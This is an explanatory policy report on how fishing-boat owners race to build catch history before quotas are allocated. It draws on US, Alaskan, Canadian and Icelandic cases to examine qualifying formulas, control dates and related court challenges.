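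Brandt's dissertation offers catch per hour as another sign of a race. Catch per hour, adjusted for stock size, nearly tripled for surf clams, from 4.5 in 1980–84 to 12.7 in 1985–88, but rose only from 6.5 to 7.3 for quahogs. The time limits could also explain this, since a crew with four hours to fish will work faster than one with thirty.

There were also more surf clams to catch. The annual limit averaged 44% higher in 1985–89 than in 1980–84, and the estimated stock was 21% larger. The fleet landed about 8% less than the limit during the negotiations, after landing all of it in the earlier period. Falling short of the limit is odd in a race for catch history, although the restrictions on fishing time may have kept owners from catching the rest.

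It's also unclear when owners began to expect quotas. The council circulated its first formal paper on them in 1986, the year the fleet peaked. But it had discussed allocations to individual boats in 1981, so some owners may already have been building up catch history in the years Brandt uses as a baseline. Part of the evidence that quahog owners didn't expect quotas is harvesters' court testimony, and they may have had an interest in saying so.

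The prospect of quotas probably brought some boats back, since owners had a strong reason to revive them and little to lose. But the data can't show how many of the 19 extra boats came for that reason.

#### Brandt's advice to regulators

Brandt recommends that regulators set a control date, preferably before negotiations start, and allocate quota to firms instead of boats. They should also negotiate openly and consider how a programme would affect fisheries that share boats or markets with the one under discussion. Brandt also recommends that federal guidelines require economists evaluating a programme to account for what owners do during negotiations. The incentive to overinvest, Brandt says, depends on how much harvests during the negotiations count towards quota, and is strongest if only those harvests count.

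Allocating quota to firms would let an owner build up catch history with the best boat and leave the others tied up. It would have helped less with surf clams, because the time limits applied to each boat, so an owner who wanted a bigger harvest needed more boats anyway. It also wouldn't stop a firm from landing more to earn more. The advice on evaluation is sound whatever caused the dip, because the late 1980s were too unusual for the surf clam fleet to be a good baseline.

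### A Canadian official who could recall no race

At least one senior official, David Bevan, doubted that owners invest ahead of quotas at all. He was the assistant deputy minister for fisheries management at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans when he appeared before a parliamentary committee in 2006. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #16 for Fisheries and Oceans in the 39th Parliament*, the discussion was mainly about limits on fishing boat size and their effect on safety.

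Bevan told the committee, according to the openparliament.ca transcript, that he couldn't recall owners investing in anticipation of individual transferable quotas. He called the idea "pretty risky", because an owner who bought a bigger boat might then receive too little quota to run it. Owners would also have to know that catch history was going to count. Lobster fishers had been investing heavily, in boats more than 27 feet wide with engines of 700 to 800 horsepower, but he attributed this to competition for the current catch. On the west coast, the last competitive seasons for halibut and sablefish had lasted nine days in one fishery and fourteen in the other. In his account, those fishers turned to quotas to escape an unacceptable situation.

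This was one official's recollection during a hearing on another subject, and he didn't claim to have checked the records. But his point about risk is a good one, at least for buying a new boat. Someone who already owns a licensed boat and sends it out for a few trips risks only fuel, repairs and wages. Bevan and Brandt could therefore both be right, and a regulator would be more likely to detect a race by checking whether idle licensed boats have started fishing than by counting orders for new ones.

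Brandt suspects that some owners in one of Bevan's examples, the British Columbia halibut fishery, were positioning themselves to receive quota. The economists Grafton, Squires and Fox found that the halibut fleet's efficiency fell between 1988 and 1991, when quotas began, and had risen again by 1994. They attributed the poor start under quotas to an initial ban on trading quota, skippers' inexperience with fishing in new months, and owners who kept more crew than they needed.

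Brandt's explanation is that owners of inefficient boats had put off leaving. A group of fishermen proposed quotas in 1988, 70% of them voted in favour in 1990, and most of the quota depended on each boat's best recent year. Owners could see that they would profit by staying until they had quota to sell. The number of boats then fell by 20% between 1991 and 1993, and by another 11% the following year. The explanation is plausible, but Brandt offers no new measurements to support it, and few of the changes in efficiency were statistically significant. If it's right, some of the people fishing to earn quota are owners who would otherwise have left, and a regulator who counted only new arrivals would miss them.

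### Alaska's halibut and sablefish

The Alaskan sablefish fleet grew much faster than the clam fleet. Hartley and Fina report in *Allocation of Individual Vessel Quota in the Alaskan Pacific Halibut and Sablefish*, a case study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that the number of active boats rose from 371 in 1985 to more than 800 in 1990. In the eastern Gulf of Alaska, the season shrank from 180 days to 20 in six years. The timing would fit a race for catch history, since the regional council committed in 1987 to studying transferable quotas for sablefish and held workshops on the options in 1988. Landings up to the end of 1990 eventually counted toward quota.

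But fishers had many other reasons to start fishing for sablefish. Foreign fleets had taken most of the catch until the mid-1980s, and their departure by 1987 left their share to American boats. The American fleet had been growing since 1981, well before the council took up sablefish quotas. Most of the newcomers were salmon fishers who wanted extra income. They could enter for a nominal fee, and managers had timed the season to avoid clashing with other fisheries.

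Halibut had attracted boats for similar reasons. Prices rose in the 1970s while the salmon fisheries closed to newcomers, and in the 1980s larger boats arrived from the crab fisheries as crab stocks declined. Hartley and Fina note that newcomers entered the halibut and sablefish fisheries at about the same rate after 1990, when landings no longer counted, as before, so catch history probably wasn't the main reason they came.

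The people who ran the system were nevertheless convinced that speculators had joined in. Pautzke and Oliver (1997), the council's executive director and deputy director, write in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut Longline* that the law requires long analysis and public consultation before a council can close a fishery to newcomers. Meanwhile, they say, owners learn what is coming, and "effort pours in" from people who want a fishing history. Councils are reluctant to set a cutoff date that has already passed, so they keep moving it forward, and the newcomers qualify.

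In a June 1983 letter, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget agency, opposed a halt to new entry in the halibut fishery. The agency acknowledged that speculators had been entering since 1978 because the council was considering limits on access.

Neither the council's staff nor the budget office said how many speculators there were or how to recognise one. *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* reports that the council listed discouraging speculative entry among the aims of its quota allocation, but this shows only that the council was worried about it. Brandt's 2005 article also goes beyond the evidence when it suggests that owners in the New England herring and Gulf snapper fisheries had "in all likelihood" begun to build up capital. These people knew the industry well and may have been right, but the figures from Alaska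 show only that the fleet grew.

### What to watch for

#### Idle boats that start fishing

Latent licences are probably the best place to look first. A regulator could list the licensed boats that landed nothing in the two or three years before talk of quotas began, and count how many have started fishing since.

Idle boats may return simply because fishing became more attractive, for example because the price or the catch limit rose or another fishery closed. Limits on each boat's fishing time can also bring them back, as they may have done with surf clams. It helps to check whether idle boats are also returning in similar fisheries where nobody is discussing quotas. A race for catch history is a more likely explanation when an owner revives a second boat while the first still has fishing time to spare.

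#### Trips that lose money

Owners racing for catch history accept losses on their extra trips. A regulator could look for such losses by comparing the value of each landing with the cost of fuel, crew and gear. These costs are hard to find out because owners keep them private. Brandt had to estimate them for the clam fleet from industry-wide averages, so a regulator would probably need a survey.

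A single unprofitable trip doesn't prove that an owner is fishing for catch history, since owners pay for fuel before they know what the boat will catch. Some owners also make unprofitable trips to keep a customer. In the clam industry, long-term contracts with processors set the harvesting schedule, and a processor could drop an owner who displeased it.

Repeated losses in one fishery are more suspicious if the same boat doesn't lose money in others. This comparison would often be possible in Alaska, where at least 95% of the boats that landed sablefish between 1985 and 1990 also landed other species.

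#### Landings just above a threshold

Where an owner needs a minimum catch to qualify, landings may bunch just above that minimum. The wreckfish programme off the south-eastern United States shows how much the last few pounds can matter. Only owners who had landed more than 5,000 pounds in 1989 or 1990 qualified, and half of the quota was divided equally among them. The National Research Council counted 49 quota holders in 1992 and reported an annual limit of two million pounds, so each equal share came to about 20,000 pounds of fish a year. An owner who stopped at 4,900 pounds would have received none of it.

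Bunching at that level could still be a coincidence. The boats could hold between 5,000 and 20,000 pounds, so one full trip in a small boat would have landed roughly the qualifying amount. False reports could also produce bunching. The regulator should check whether the same pattern appears in years before anyone had proposed the threshold. If it does, boat size is the more likely cause.

When the qualifying threshold is very low, the regulator should look instead for boats that made one small trip and then stopped. For example, the Alaskan council's 1983 proposal to halt new entry to the halibut fishery would have admitted anyone with one legal landing in five years, so a speculator could have qualified with a single small trip.

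#### New boats after a council meeting

Councils usually discuss quotas because a fleet is already growing, so a jump in entry soon after the first discussion suggests a race for catch history but does not prove one. The surf clam fleet, for example, grew from 119 boats in 1984 to 130 in 1985, before the council circulated its first formal paper on quotas. A regulator should therefore compare entry after the first discussion with the trend before it, and with entry into other fisheries the same boats could have joined.

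Newcomers are also normal in a part-time fishery. An average of 3,275 boat owners a year landed Alaskan halibut between 1984 and 1990, yet 5,484 people qualified for quota because they had landed some in at least one of the last three of those years. Many of them had evidently come and gone for reasons other than quota.

It is harder to tell whether wreckfish boats were racing for catch history. Two boats fished for wreckfish in 1987, and 80 had permits by 1991. Some may have come for the quota, but the widow rockfish fleet had grown nearly as fast after one skipper's lucky find, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that they did.

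The prices of second-hand boats can show whether owners expect catch history to count towards future quotas. Hartley and Fina report that after the halibut and sablefish programme, Alaskan fishers came to expect similar allocations in other fisheries, and boats with more catch history began to sell for more than similar boats with less. A regulator could use that premium to estimate how much buyers value a tonne of catch history. Part of the premium may instead reflect equipment, because boats that have caught more are often better equipped.

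## Choosing the qualifying years and the formula

A regulator who can't tell which owners are racing can still make racing less worthwhile. The earlier estimate of an extra tonne's value, V(1 − s)/H, assumed that catch history would decide the whole allocation and that every qualifying year would count equally. Without those assumptions, the tonne is worth about

aVw(1 − s)/H

where a is the fraction of the quota that the regulator divides by history, w is the weight on this year's landings, and H is the fleet's total history after weighting each year. If this year's landings don't count, w is zero and owners have nothing to race for. The other choices only raise or lower the reward, and they move quota from some owners to others in the process.

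### Three boats under four formulas

Suppose three boats of equal size share a fishery. The veteran landed 100 tonnes in each of the past five years. The newcomer started in year four and landed 100 tonnes in each of years four and five. The third boat landed 100 tonnes in each of the first four years and nothing in year five, because its owner was ill.

The table gives each boat's share of the quota. The figures in brackets are the percentage points a boat would add to its share by landing 10 more tonnes in year five, if the other two boats changed nothing.

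| Landings that count | Veteran | Newcomer | Boat idle in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year five only | 50% (+2.4) | 50% (+2.4) | 0% (+4.8) |
| All five years | 45.5% (+0.5) | 18.2% (+0.7) | 36.4% (+0.6) |
| Each boat's best four years | 40% (+0.6) | 20% (+0.8) | 40% (0) |
| Years one to three | 50% (0) | 0% (0) | 50% (0) |

With an annual limit of 200 tonnes, each percentage point equals 2 tonnes of fish a year. If only year five counts, the sick owner could hire a skipper for one 10-tonne trip and get 9.5 tonnes of quota every year afterwards. The same trip would earn about 1.1 tonnes a year if all five years count, and nothing under either of the other two formulas.

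### When the period ends, and how long it lasts

Ending the qualifying period in the past is the only one of these choices that completely removes the reward for racing. If only years one to three count, nobody gains quota by fishing harder in year five. But the newcomer gets no quota, and owners who suspect that the regulator will add year five later still have some reason to race.

A longer qualifying period reduces the quota gained from each tonne caught, though this helps deter speculative fishing mainly if most of the period has already passed. It also shifts quota from recent arrivals to people with long records, including some who have stopped fishing.

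### Leaving out bad years

Many formulas let each boat drop its worst year or two, so that an illness or a broken engine doesn't permanently reduce the owner's share of the fishery. This also removes the incentive to make a few quick trips to raise the catch in a bad year, as the third boat shows.

The reward goes up a little for everyone else, because the quota is divided among less total history. The veteran's gain from 10 extra tonnes rises from 0.49 to 0.59 points. Owners who know the rule in advance can also rest in one year and fish harder in the others.

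The more years a formula drops, the more it favours boats whose catches vary widely from year to year. For example, in 1991 the Canadian government averaged the best two years out of four for each Scotia-Fundy trawler licence (Shotton 2001, *Case studies on the allocation of transferable quota rights in fisheries*). Under that rule, a boat that landed 200 tonnes every other year would get twice as much quota as one that landed 100 tonnes every year, although both landed 400 tonnes over the four years.

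The best-two average also confused people. It overstated the fleet's normal catch, so owners received only about half a tonne of quota for each tonne of catch history overall, and as little as 0.22 tonnes for haddock in one group. Liew, who wrote that chapter, attributes most of the complaints about low quotas to owners who hadn't realised this.

The alternative is to adjust individual records. Iceland raised the shares of boats that had been under major repair or had joined the fleet after 1981. Canada allowed appeals on top of the best-two rule and ended up with five formulas for boats with incomplete records. For example, an owner whose only full year was 1989 was credited with 133% of that year's catch. Officials found the system extremely complex and simplified it for later allocations. Dropping a year or two for everybody seems better, since officials don't have to judge anyone's hardship.

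### Extra weight for recent years, boat size and equal shares

Counting recent years twice helps newcomers. If years four and five count double, the newcomer's share rises from 18.2% to 25%, while the idle boat's falls from 36.4% to 31.3%. But 10 extra tonnes in year five then add 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.5 to 0.7, so extra weight is a poor choice while the qualifying period is still open. Once the period has closed, the weights affect only who gets the quota, if owners hadn't guessed them beforehand.

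A regulator can also help newcomers by allocating part of the quota on some basis other than catch. If it allocates a fifth by boat size and the rest by five-year catch history, the newcomer gets 21.2%, and the reward for each extra tonne caught falls by a fifth. Owners may respond by buying bigger boats, though, and a boat that is 10% longer, wider and deeper has a third more volume.

Equal shares have the same effect on the reward for an extra tonne, and owners can't increase them by building bigger boats. Iceland divided its herring and inshore shrimp quotas equally among eligible boats. It divided two-thirds of its capelin quota equally and one-third by hold capacity. But each qualifying boat gets the same equal share however little it has fished, which attracts new boats if owners still have time to qualify.

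### Whether history belongs to the boat or the owner

Boats change hands, so the formula has to specify whether catch history stays with the boat or with the person who owned it when it landed the fish. In the surf clam programme it stayed with the boat, so whoever owned the boat at the time of the allocation received quota for all its past landings, including those made under earlier owners. A replacement boat was credited with the record of the one it replaced.

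Under this rule, people can acquire catch history by buying boats. McCay and Brandt report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights* that one surf clam fleet reached 28 boats, partly because each boat came with its own fishing hours. The National Research Council describes entrepreneurs who collected idle and even sunken boats, hoping to combine their permits. Buying existing catch history does less damage to the stock than landing more clams, but it favours buyers with cash and keeps worn-out boats registered.

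Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme credited a boat's catch history to the person who owned or leased it when the fish were landed. Someone who sold a boat in 1989 kept credit for its earlier landings, and the buyer got none for them. This rule rewards the people who took the financial risk, but some of them will have retired by the time they receive quota.

Whether the catch record goes with the boat makes little difference to an owner who races to build catch history now and keeps the boat until the allocation, but it matters more to one who plans to sell before then. If the record goes with the boat, the seller can still profit from extra landings through a higher sale price.

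### The surf clam formula

The 1990 surf clam programme combined most of these choices. For boats from mid-Atlantic ports, which were the great majority, officials took the landings from 1979 to 1988, left out each boat's two worst years and counted the last four years twice. They then calculated

boat's share = 0.8 × (boat's weighted catch ÷ fleet's weighted catch) + 0.2 × (boat's volume ÷ fleet's volume)

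where volume is length times width times depth. (In one passage McCay and Brandt give the double-weighted years as 1983 to 1988, but their own statement of the formula says the last four years, as does the National Research Council's.)

The weights undid much of the benefit of using a period as long as ten years. Take a boat with fairly steady landings whose two worst years came before 1985. Its four remaining early years each counted once and its four late years each counted twice, for a total weight of 12. Landings in 1985–88 therefore determined two-thirds of the history part, or 53% of the whole quota. Under a plain ten-year average, those years would have determined 40% of the quota. Owners were negotiating the programme during those same years and, if McCay and Brandt are right, running more boats partly because they expected an allocation based on past landings.

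Newer participants had complained of large mortgages and bigger replacement boats but weak catch records. The 20% for size was meant for them, and McCay, in Shotton, calls it a key element in reaching agreement. It also went to boats that had hardly fished, because any permitted boat that had landed some clams during the ten years could qualify. With about 140 boats and the 1990 limit of 2.85 million bushels, an average-sized boat received roughly 4,000 bushels a year for its size alone. An owner who foresaw the rule would therefore have had good reason to send a large idle boat out once.

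*Protecting Common Property Resources Through the Marketplace* (Marvin 1992) says the government included ocean quahogs in the programme largely because it expected surf clam quotas to have spill-over effects. The quahog formula averaged a boat's landings over the years it had actually fished between 1979 and 1988, leaving out the lowest. This was very generous to newcomers. If a boat had fished for two years, only the better one counted, so an extra bushel in that year raised its average by a full bushel. For a boat with ten years' landings, an extra bushel raised the average by a ninth of a bushel. The formula could have led newcomers to race fiercely to build up catch history, but most quahog owners don't seem to have expected quotas.

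### The halibut and sablefish formula

Alaska's formula had two steps, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sablefish and halibut QS* still sets out. To qualify, a person had to have owned or leased a boat that landed either species legally, with fixed gear such as longlines, in 1988, 1989 or 1990. Officials then added up the person's landings in each area, using the best five of the seven years from 1984 to 1990 for halibut and the best five of the six years from 1985 to 1990 for sablefish. Each pound became one unit of quota share. Leaving aside adjustments and the quota set aside for villages in western Alaska, a person's quota each year is

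area's catch limit × person's units ÷ all units in the area

The council chose several qualifying years partly to protect people who had missed a season through illness or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Having done that, it refused all hardship appeals. It also wanted to spread the windfall widely and let people decide afterwards whether to buy, sell or keep fishing, as Hartley and Fina explain in their chapter in Shotton.

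The formula greatly reduced the value of one good season. For halibut area 3A, *1995 Quota Share Pools and Total Allowable Catches* lists 185.8 million units and a catch limit of 20 million pounds in the first year of quotas. An extra pound landed in a year that counted therefore added about 0.11 pounds of annual quota. For sablefish in the south-east, it added 0.19 pounds. If the regulator had used a single year, and the limit had equalled that year's catch, an extra pound landed would have added nearly a pound of annual quota.

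People who had fished for only one year were the main losers. Hartley and Fina estimate that they received quota equal to about 20% of what they had caught that year. That estimate fits south-eastern sablefish but looks too high for halibut in area 3A. Many found the quota too small to fish profitably and sold it within a few years.

The qualifying step was easier to exploit. Someone who landed 50,000 pounds of halibut in area 3A between 1984 and 1987 and then quit would have received no quota. With one small landing by the end of 1990, their whole record would have counted, giving them a quota of about 5,400 pounds a year. The council could have prevented this by counting only landings from the years that decided who qualified, but people would then have had much less protection against a bad season.

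### When new catches keep counting

All of these formulas use a qualifying period that eventually ends. With a rolling period, the regulator instead recalculates the shares every year from, say, the latest three years of landings, so the current year's catch always counts toward future shares.

An extra tonne then earns a small boat about a third of a tonne of quota in each of the next three years, assuming the catch limit stays close to the fleet's landings. After that it drops out of the record. In total, the owner gains one tonne of quota for one year. Under a fixed three-year period, the owner would gain a third of a tonne every year for the life of the programme. At the red snapper prices given earlier, the rolling reward is worth between about a quarter and a half as much as the fixed one. But owners can earn it again every year, so the race continues for as long as the programme does.

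A rolling period also penalises restraint. An owner who leaves 30 tonnes in the sea this year loses about 10 tonnes of quota in each of the next three years. Where officials enforce individual quotas strictly, owners can't simply land more fish, so they have a reason to lease quota they don't need or to falsify their records. Britain used rolling three-year records until 1999, and some fishers reported catches from areas where they hadn't fished.

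Iceland fixed its qualifying years and then partly reopened them. Its 1984 quotas for cod and other bottom fish were based on each boat's average share of the catch in 1981–83, but in 1985–87 owners who chose effort limits instead of a quota could use new catches to claim a bigger quota later. If an owner had a quota of 100 tonnes but could land 150 in the fishing time allowed under an effort limit, switching would bring in 50 more tonnes immediately as well as a bigger future quota. An owner who kept the quota couldn't improve the boat's record in the same way, and that owner's share of the total shrank whenever someone else's claim grew.

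Runolfsson and Arnason, who describe the option in Shotton, conclude that the allocation was an extended process rather than a single event. They don't measure how much extra fishing it caused, but the incentive is clear, and it probably favoured owners with powerful boats, who could catch the most in a limited time.

Iceland later adopted a general rule of using the previous three years' catches when it brings another fishery under quotas. Anyone who starts fishing an unregulated stock there can therefore predict the formula and has some reason to build up landings before the government sets a limit.

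### Who an old period leaves out

The main trade-off is that owners can't add landings to a period that has already ended, but an old period leaves out people who started fishing after it. In Alaska, landings after 1990 earned no quota and the programme began in 1995, so four whole seasons of fishing didn't count.

Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission (CFEC) compared the catches in those four seasons with the quota allocations. Operations that received no sablefish quota in the area where they fished had taken 26.7% of the sablefish. CFEC's *Entities that received initial allocations of QS* shows that future quota recipients' share of the sablefish catch fell from 82.3% in 1991 to 67.6% in 1994. The change was smaller for halibut. In area 3A, the share caught by people who would get no quota there rose from 11.9% to 15.2%, according to CFEC's *Halibut fishing operations that DID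 NOT receive an initial allocation*.

Depending on the area, between 36% and 59% of the people who received sablefish quota had no recorded catch there in those four years. Some had retired. Others had never fished in the area and received quota as compensation for fish that the programme had set aside for villages elsewhere.

These figures overstate the harm somewhat. About half of the boat owners left out of the sablefish allocation had fished in only one of the four years. Many of those left out received quota for another area or for halibut, including 61 of the 108 in the western Gulf of Alaska. Turnover was also normal. In some areas and years, more than half of the sablefish permit holders hadn't fished there the year before, so even a qualifying period ending in 1993 would have missed many of those fishing in 1994.

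An old qualifying period therefore does the least harm where the same boats fish year after year. Where turnover is high, the period needs to end more recently, or the formula needs to reserve some quota for present fishers. American councils must by law consider present fishers in any case.

A small minimum allocation can do this without rewarding large catches. Scotia-Fundy guaranteed seven tonnes to each licence in one group, while licence holders in the other group voted down a minimum of 50 tonnes. Once an owner has qualified, landing more fish doesn't increase the minimum. But outsiders still have a reason to qualify, so the regulator has to set a cutoff date for the minimum as well.

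## Announcing a control date and defending it

Owners can't race for catch history if the qualifying period has already ended. But American councils often take years to settle on that period, and boats keep landing fish in the meantime. A council can try to close the period early by announcing a control date. The announcement is just a warning, so it works only if owners expect the council to stick to the date.

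### From a council vote to a final rule

In the United States, eight regional councils design the rules for federal fisheries, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and issues them. A control date usually starts with a vote at a council meeting. The council then asks the agency to publish the date in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. The agency does so in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which it uses to alert the public to a possible rule before anyone has drafted it.

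Several of the notices collected in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) also advise fishers to keep records of their participation, since a later rule may depend on who fished when. The agency sometimes writes to permit holders too. In *Control Date for the General Category Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery*, regional administrator Kurkul told them about a 2004 control date and called the notice "purely advisory". Her letter presumably didn't reach people who had no permit yet, whom the agency most wanted to discourage.

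The council then develops the programme by comparing alternatives, hearing testimony and voting on an amendment to the fishery's management plan. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and issues a final rule. Only the final rule gives the qualifying years legal force, and they can end before, on or after the control date.

The notice therefore binds nobody. The Pacific Fishery Management Council reserves the right to choose another date, use no date, or drop the whole idea. Fishers who were active before the date aren't guaranteed a place either. This is probably unavoidable, because the law requires a council to weigh many factors before it limits access, and the council hasn't yet studied them when it announces the date.

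| Fishery | Control date | Notice published | What may not count after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish | 9 April 1998 | 6 October 1998 | Landings |
| Pacific groundfish trawl | 6 November 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Landings |
| Atlantic scallops, general category | 1 November 2004 | 1 November 2004 | Entry and landings |
| Western Gulf of Alaska trawl | 1 March 2013 | March 2013 | Landings |
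| Longfin squid | 16 May 2013 | 16 May 2013 | Landings, especially by idle boats |
| Bering Sea yellowfin sole, offshore | 13 October 2015 | 19 November 2015 | Entry |
| Northeast for-hire boats | 11 February 2025 | 25 August 2025 | Entry |

### New boats and extra landings

A control date can discourage newcomers from entering the fishery and people already in it from fishing more.

The yellowfin sole date is mainly about entry. In *Control Date for the Trawl Limited Access Fishery for Yellowfin Sole* (2015), the National Marine Fisheries Service warned that anyone participating after 13 October 2015 might not keep access to the fishery. It didn't mention discounting later landings by boats already in the fishery. If the council later allocated quota by catch history, those boats could still gain by fishing harder. In the earlier example of a hundred identical boats, the fleet landed 3,000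 extra tonnes even though no new boats entered.

According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* page, the council set a 1998 control date for Pacific groundfish landings to stop fishers from "amassing catch history". It announced that no programme it proposed would consider catch landed after 9 April. It planned to count landings only through the 1997 season, so fish landed in the first months of 1998 would not have counted either.

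If the allocation depends entirely on catch history, a cutoff date for landings also discourages speculative newcomers, because they can't build a record that counts. But a formula that includes equal shares or a minimum allocation also needs a cutoff date for entry, since newcomers could otherwise qualify for quota without a catch record.

In a fishery already closed to new permits, the main concern is idle boats. The squid fishery had been closed since 1996, and 375 boats held permits. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History and To Limit Speculative Entry* (2013) reported that roughly 95 to 120 of them had accounted for 95% of the longfin squid landings since 2003. More than 250 permitted boats were therefore landing little or nothing, and the council set the date partly to discourage their owners from reactivating them.

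### When to set the date

Ideally, a council would set the date before anyone starts talking about quotas, so that by the time owners expected quotas, new landings would no longer count. This is hard to arrange because a council has to discuss the date in public, which is itself a sign that quotas may be coming.

The Pacific council came fairly close in 2000, when it was writing its first management plan for tuna, billfish and sharks. It knew that a new plan often sets off a rush to enter, and it feared that fishers facing tighter limits on groundfish and salmon would switch to these species. It chose 9 March 2000 as the control date, though in May it still hadn't decided whether the fishery needed any limit on entry.

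The North Pacific council acted later in the case of yellowfin sole. On 13 October 2015, fishers testified that several new vessels had joined the fishery that year, and that these might reduce established boats' catches and increase the accidental catch of halibut. The council set the control date as that same day, so nobody had time to rush in before it. But the new vessels had already joined, so the date did not count against them. The council could still choose an earlier date, though the owners of those vessels would then have had no warning.

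The timing of a fishing season can help a council choose a control date. In the Western Gulf of Alaska, the council chose 1 March 2013 because trawlers were expected to finish most of that year's groundfish fishing by then, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Most of the year's catch could then count, and owners who heard about the council's February decision to develop a new programme had at most a few weeks to add to their records. The agency argued that publishing the notice close to the control date would avoid both a rush beforehand and unfairness to people who fished afterwards without knowing about it.

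#### Dates that come before their notices

None of the notices in the table sets a control date later than its own publication. A future date would give owners a reason to land as much as they could before it.

The opposite problem is a long gap between the control date and the notice. The 1998 groundfish notice appeared six months after its control date. The gap was slightly longer for charter and party boats in the Northeast, which take paying customers fishing for summer flounder, scup, black sea bass and bluefish. The Mid-Atlantic council voted for a control date of 11 February 2025, and the agency published it in the Federal Register (2025) on 25 August.

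Anyone with a valid vessel registration could get a federal permit for those fisheries during those six and a half months, and still could after the notice came out. Someone who bought a charter boat in May 2025 may or may not have heard about the vote from other captains. The programme was at an early stage. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *April 2025 Council Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that managers had agreed that month to deal with data collection separately and to keep working on how to manage for-hire boats and private anglers.

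Backdating seems the lesser of the two mistakes. It treats some latecomers harshly, but a council can correct that in the final rule, whereas it can't put back fish that owners caught to beat a deadline.

### When owners don't believe the date

A control date can make a race worse if it convinces owners that quotas are coming but not that the date will hold.

In the earlier example, a tonne of catch history would be worth $10,000 if quotas arrived and the current year counted, with a discount factor of 0.8. An owner who has heard only rumours might see a 10% chance of quotas and, if they come, a 50% chance that this year's landings will count. The expected reward for an extra tonne is then $400. After the agency publishes a control date, the owner might see a 60% chance of quotas and, if they come, a 20% chance that the council will abandon the date and count this year. That raises the expected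 reward to $960. The notice would reduce the reward only if the owner put the chance of abandonment below about one in twelve.

This matters most for people who hadn't been following the council. Owners who attend the meetings already know that quotas are under discussion, so they learn little from the notice except that landings after the control date are less likely to count toward a quota.

The National Marine Fisheries Service made a similar argument when it defended its cutoff for Pacific whiting quotas in 2010. Judge Ikuta (2016), in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, quotes the agency as saying that if councils kept announcing and abandoning control dates, a new one would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". The agency added that abandoning the date would reward speculators at the expense of those who had taken the warning seriously.

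#### Do councils keep their dates?

Regulators sometimes keep to the control date they announced. The Pacific council announced a control date of 5 November 1997 for sardines, mackerel and similar fish. When it later limited entry to the southern part of that fishery, a boat needed at least 100 tonnes of landings between the start of 1993 and the control date to qualify.

In other cases, councils added new control dates as the old ones aged. The Pacific council set one for the open-access part of its groundfish fishery in November 1999 and another in September 2006. The Mid-Atlantic council reaffirmed its squid date of 20 May 2003 in January 2010 and added a third date in 2013.

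The 1998 groundfish date fared worse. The council had said that any programme it proposed would not count catch landed after 9 April 1998. But when trawl quotas began in 2011, the formula for whiting, one of the species in that fishery, counted landings through 2003. The 1998 discussions had centred on other species and measures, so the council may have seen the quotas as a separate matter. Still, a whiting skipper who took the announcement literally and fished less from 1998 would have ended up with less quota than one who ignored it.

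### Do control dates deter anyone?

There is little evidence that control dates discourage speculation. The Western Gulf, yellowfin sole, squid and for-hire notices all give this as a purpose, but none cites a fishery where an earlier control date had worked.

The best-documented candidate is the "general category" fleet for Atlantic scallops. These were smaller operations that could land up to 400 pounds a trip, and anyone could get a permit. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery; Amendment 11* (2008) gives figures for two years:

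| Year | General category permits | Boats that landed scallops |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,992 | 181 |
| 2005 | 2,950 | More than 600 |

The growth worried the New England council, which asked for a control date. The National Marine Fisheries Service set it at 1 November 2004 and wrote in *Fishery conservation and management* (2004) that one aim was to discourage speculative entry.

More than 600 boats still landed scallops in the year after the control date. We can't tell from two years of figures, eleven years apart, whether entry slowed after November 2004. Most of the growth could have come before the date, in which case the date might have worked well, or boats could have kept arriving at the old rate.

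The New England Fishery Management Council's *Draft Amendment 11 to the Atlantic Sea Scallop FMP* (2007) estimated that about 469 boats would qualify if the rules required a permit before the control date and 1,000 pounds of landings in any one year since 1994. So at least 130 or so of the boats that landed scallops in 2005 would not have qualified. Some of them may have arrived after the control date or increased their fishing too late, but it's quite possible that all of them had only ever landed small amounts, because incidental catches were common in this fishery.

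The council kept to the control date, whatever effect it had on entry. All three qualifying periods in the draft ended on 1 November 2004, as did the period in the final rule, which began in March 2000.

The date was also late enough to benefit early movers. A boat could qualify for a quota permit by landing 1,000 pounds in one year, which took three trips at the 400-pound limit. Two smaller permits required no landings, only a general category permit held on the control date. One allowed 200 pounds a trip in the northern Gulf of Maine, and the other 40 pounds a trip anywhere. A speculator who filled in a form in October 2004 could have received one of these smaller permits.

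The Pacific whiting fishery offers weak evidence that control dates don't deter people much. Two companies in a 2016 court case over whiting quotas participated much more in the years just before 2010 than before their cutoffs, despite the control date. But they may have wanted the fish rather than the quota. A good test would compare entry before and after a control date with entry into a similar fishery that had none.

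A control date can be useful even if it deters nobody. It lets the council leave out later landings when it allocates quota without surprising people, so speculators gain no quota from fish they caught after the date. But the council then has to defend an old cutoff against everyone who has fished since.

### Why an old date invites lawsuits

The main US fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, requires councils to consider "present participation in the fishery" when they limit access and current harvests when they allocate quota. But a control date is meant to exclude recent fishing, and it excludes more the longer the council takes to act.

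Judges ask whether the agency considered the factors in the law and rationally explained its choice, not whether a different cutoff would have been better. The rule stands if the agency did both; otherwise it is "arbitrary and capricious", and the court can send it back.

#### Halibut and sablefish

The first major test concerned the Alaskan halibut and sablefish programme, which required a landing between 1988 and 1990. The Secretary of Commerce didn't issue the final rule until 9 November 1993.

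The plaintiffs in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* argued that fishing from 1988 to 1990 no longer counted as "present" participation. Judge Kleinfeld (1996) acknowledged that someone who last fished in 1988 would get quota, while someone who fished only from 1991 to 1993 would not. According to the complaint, one plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987, and again in 1992. He got no quota because he spent the three qualifying years fishing for salmon elsewhere.

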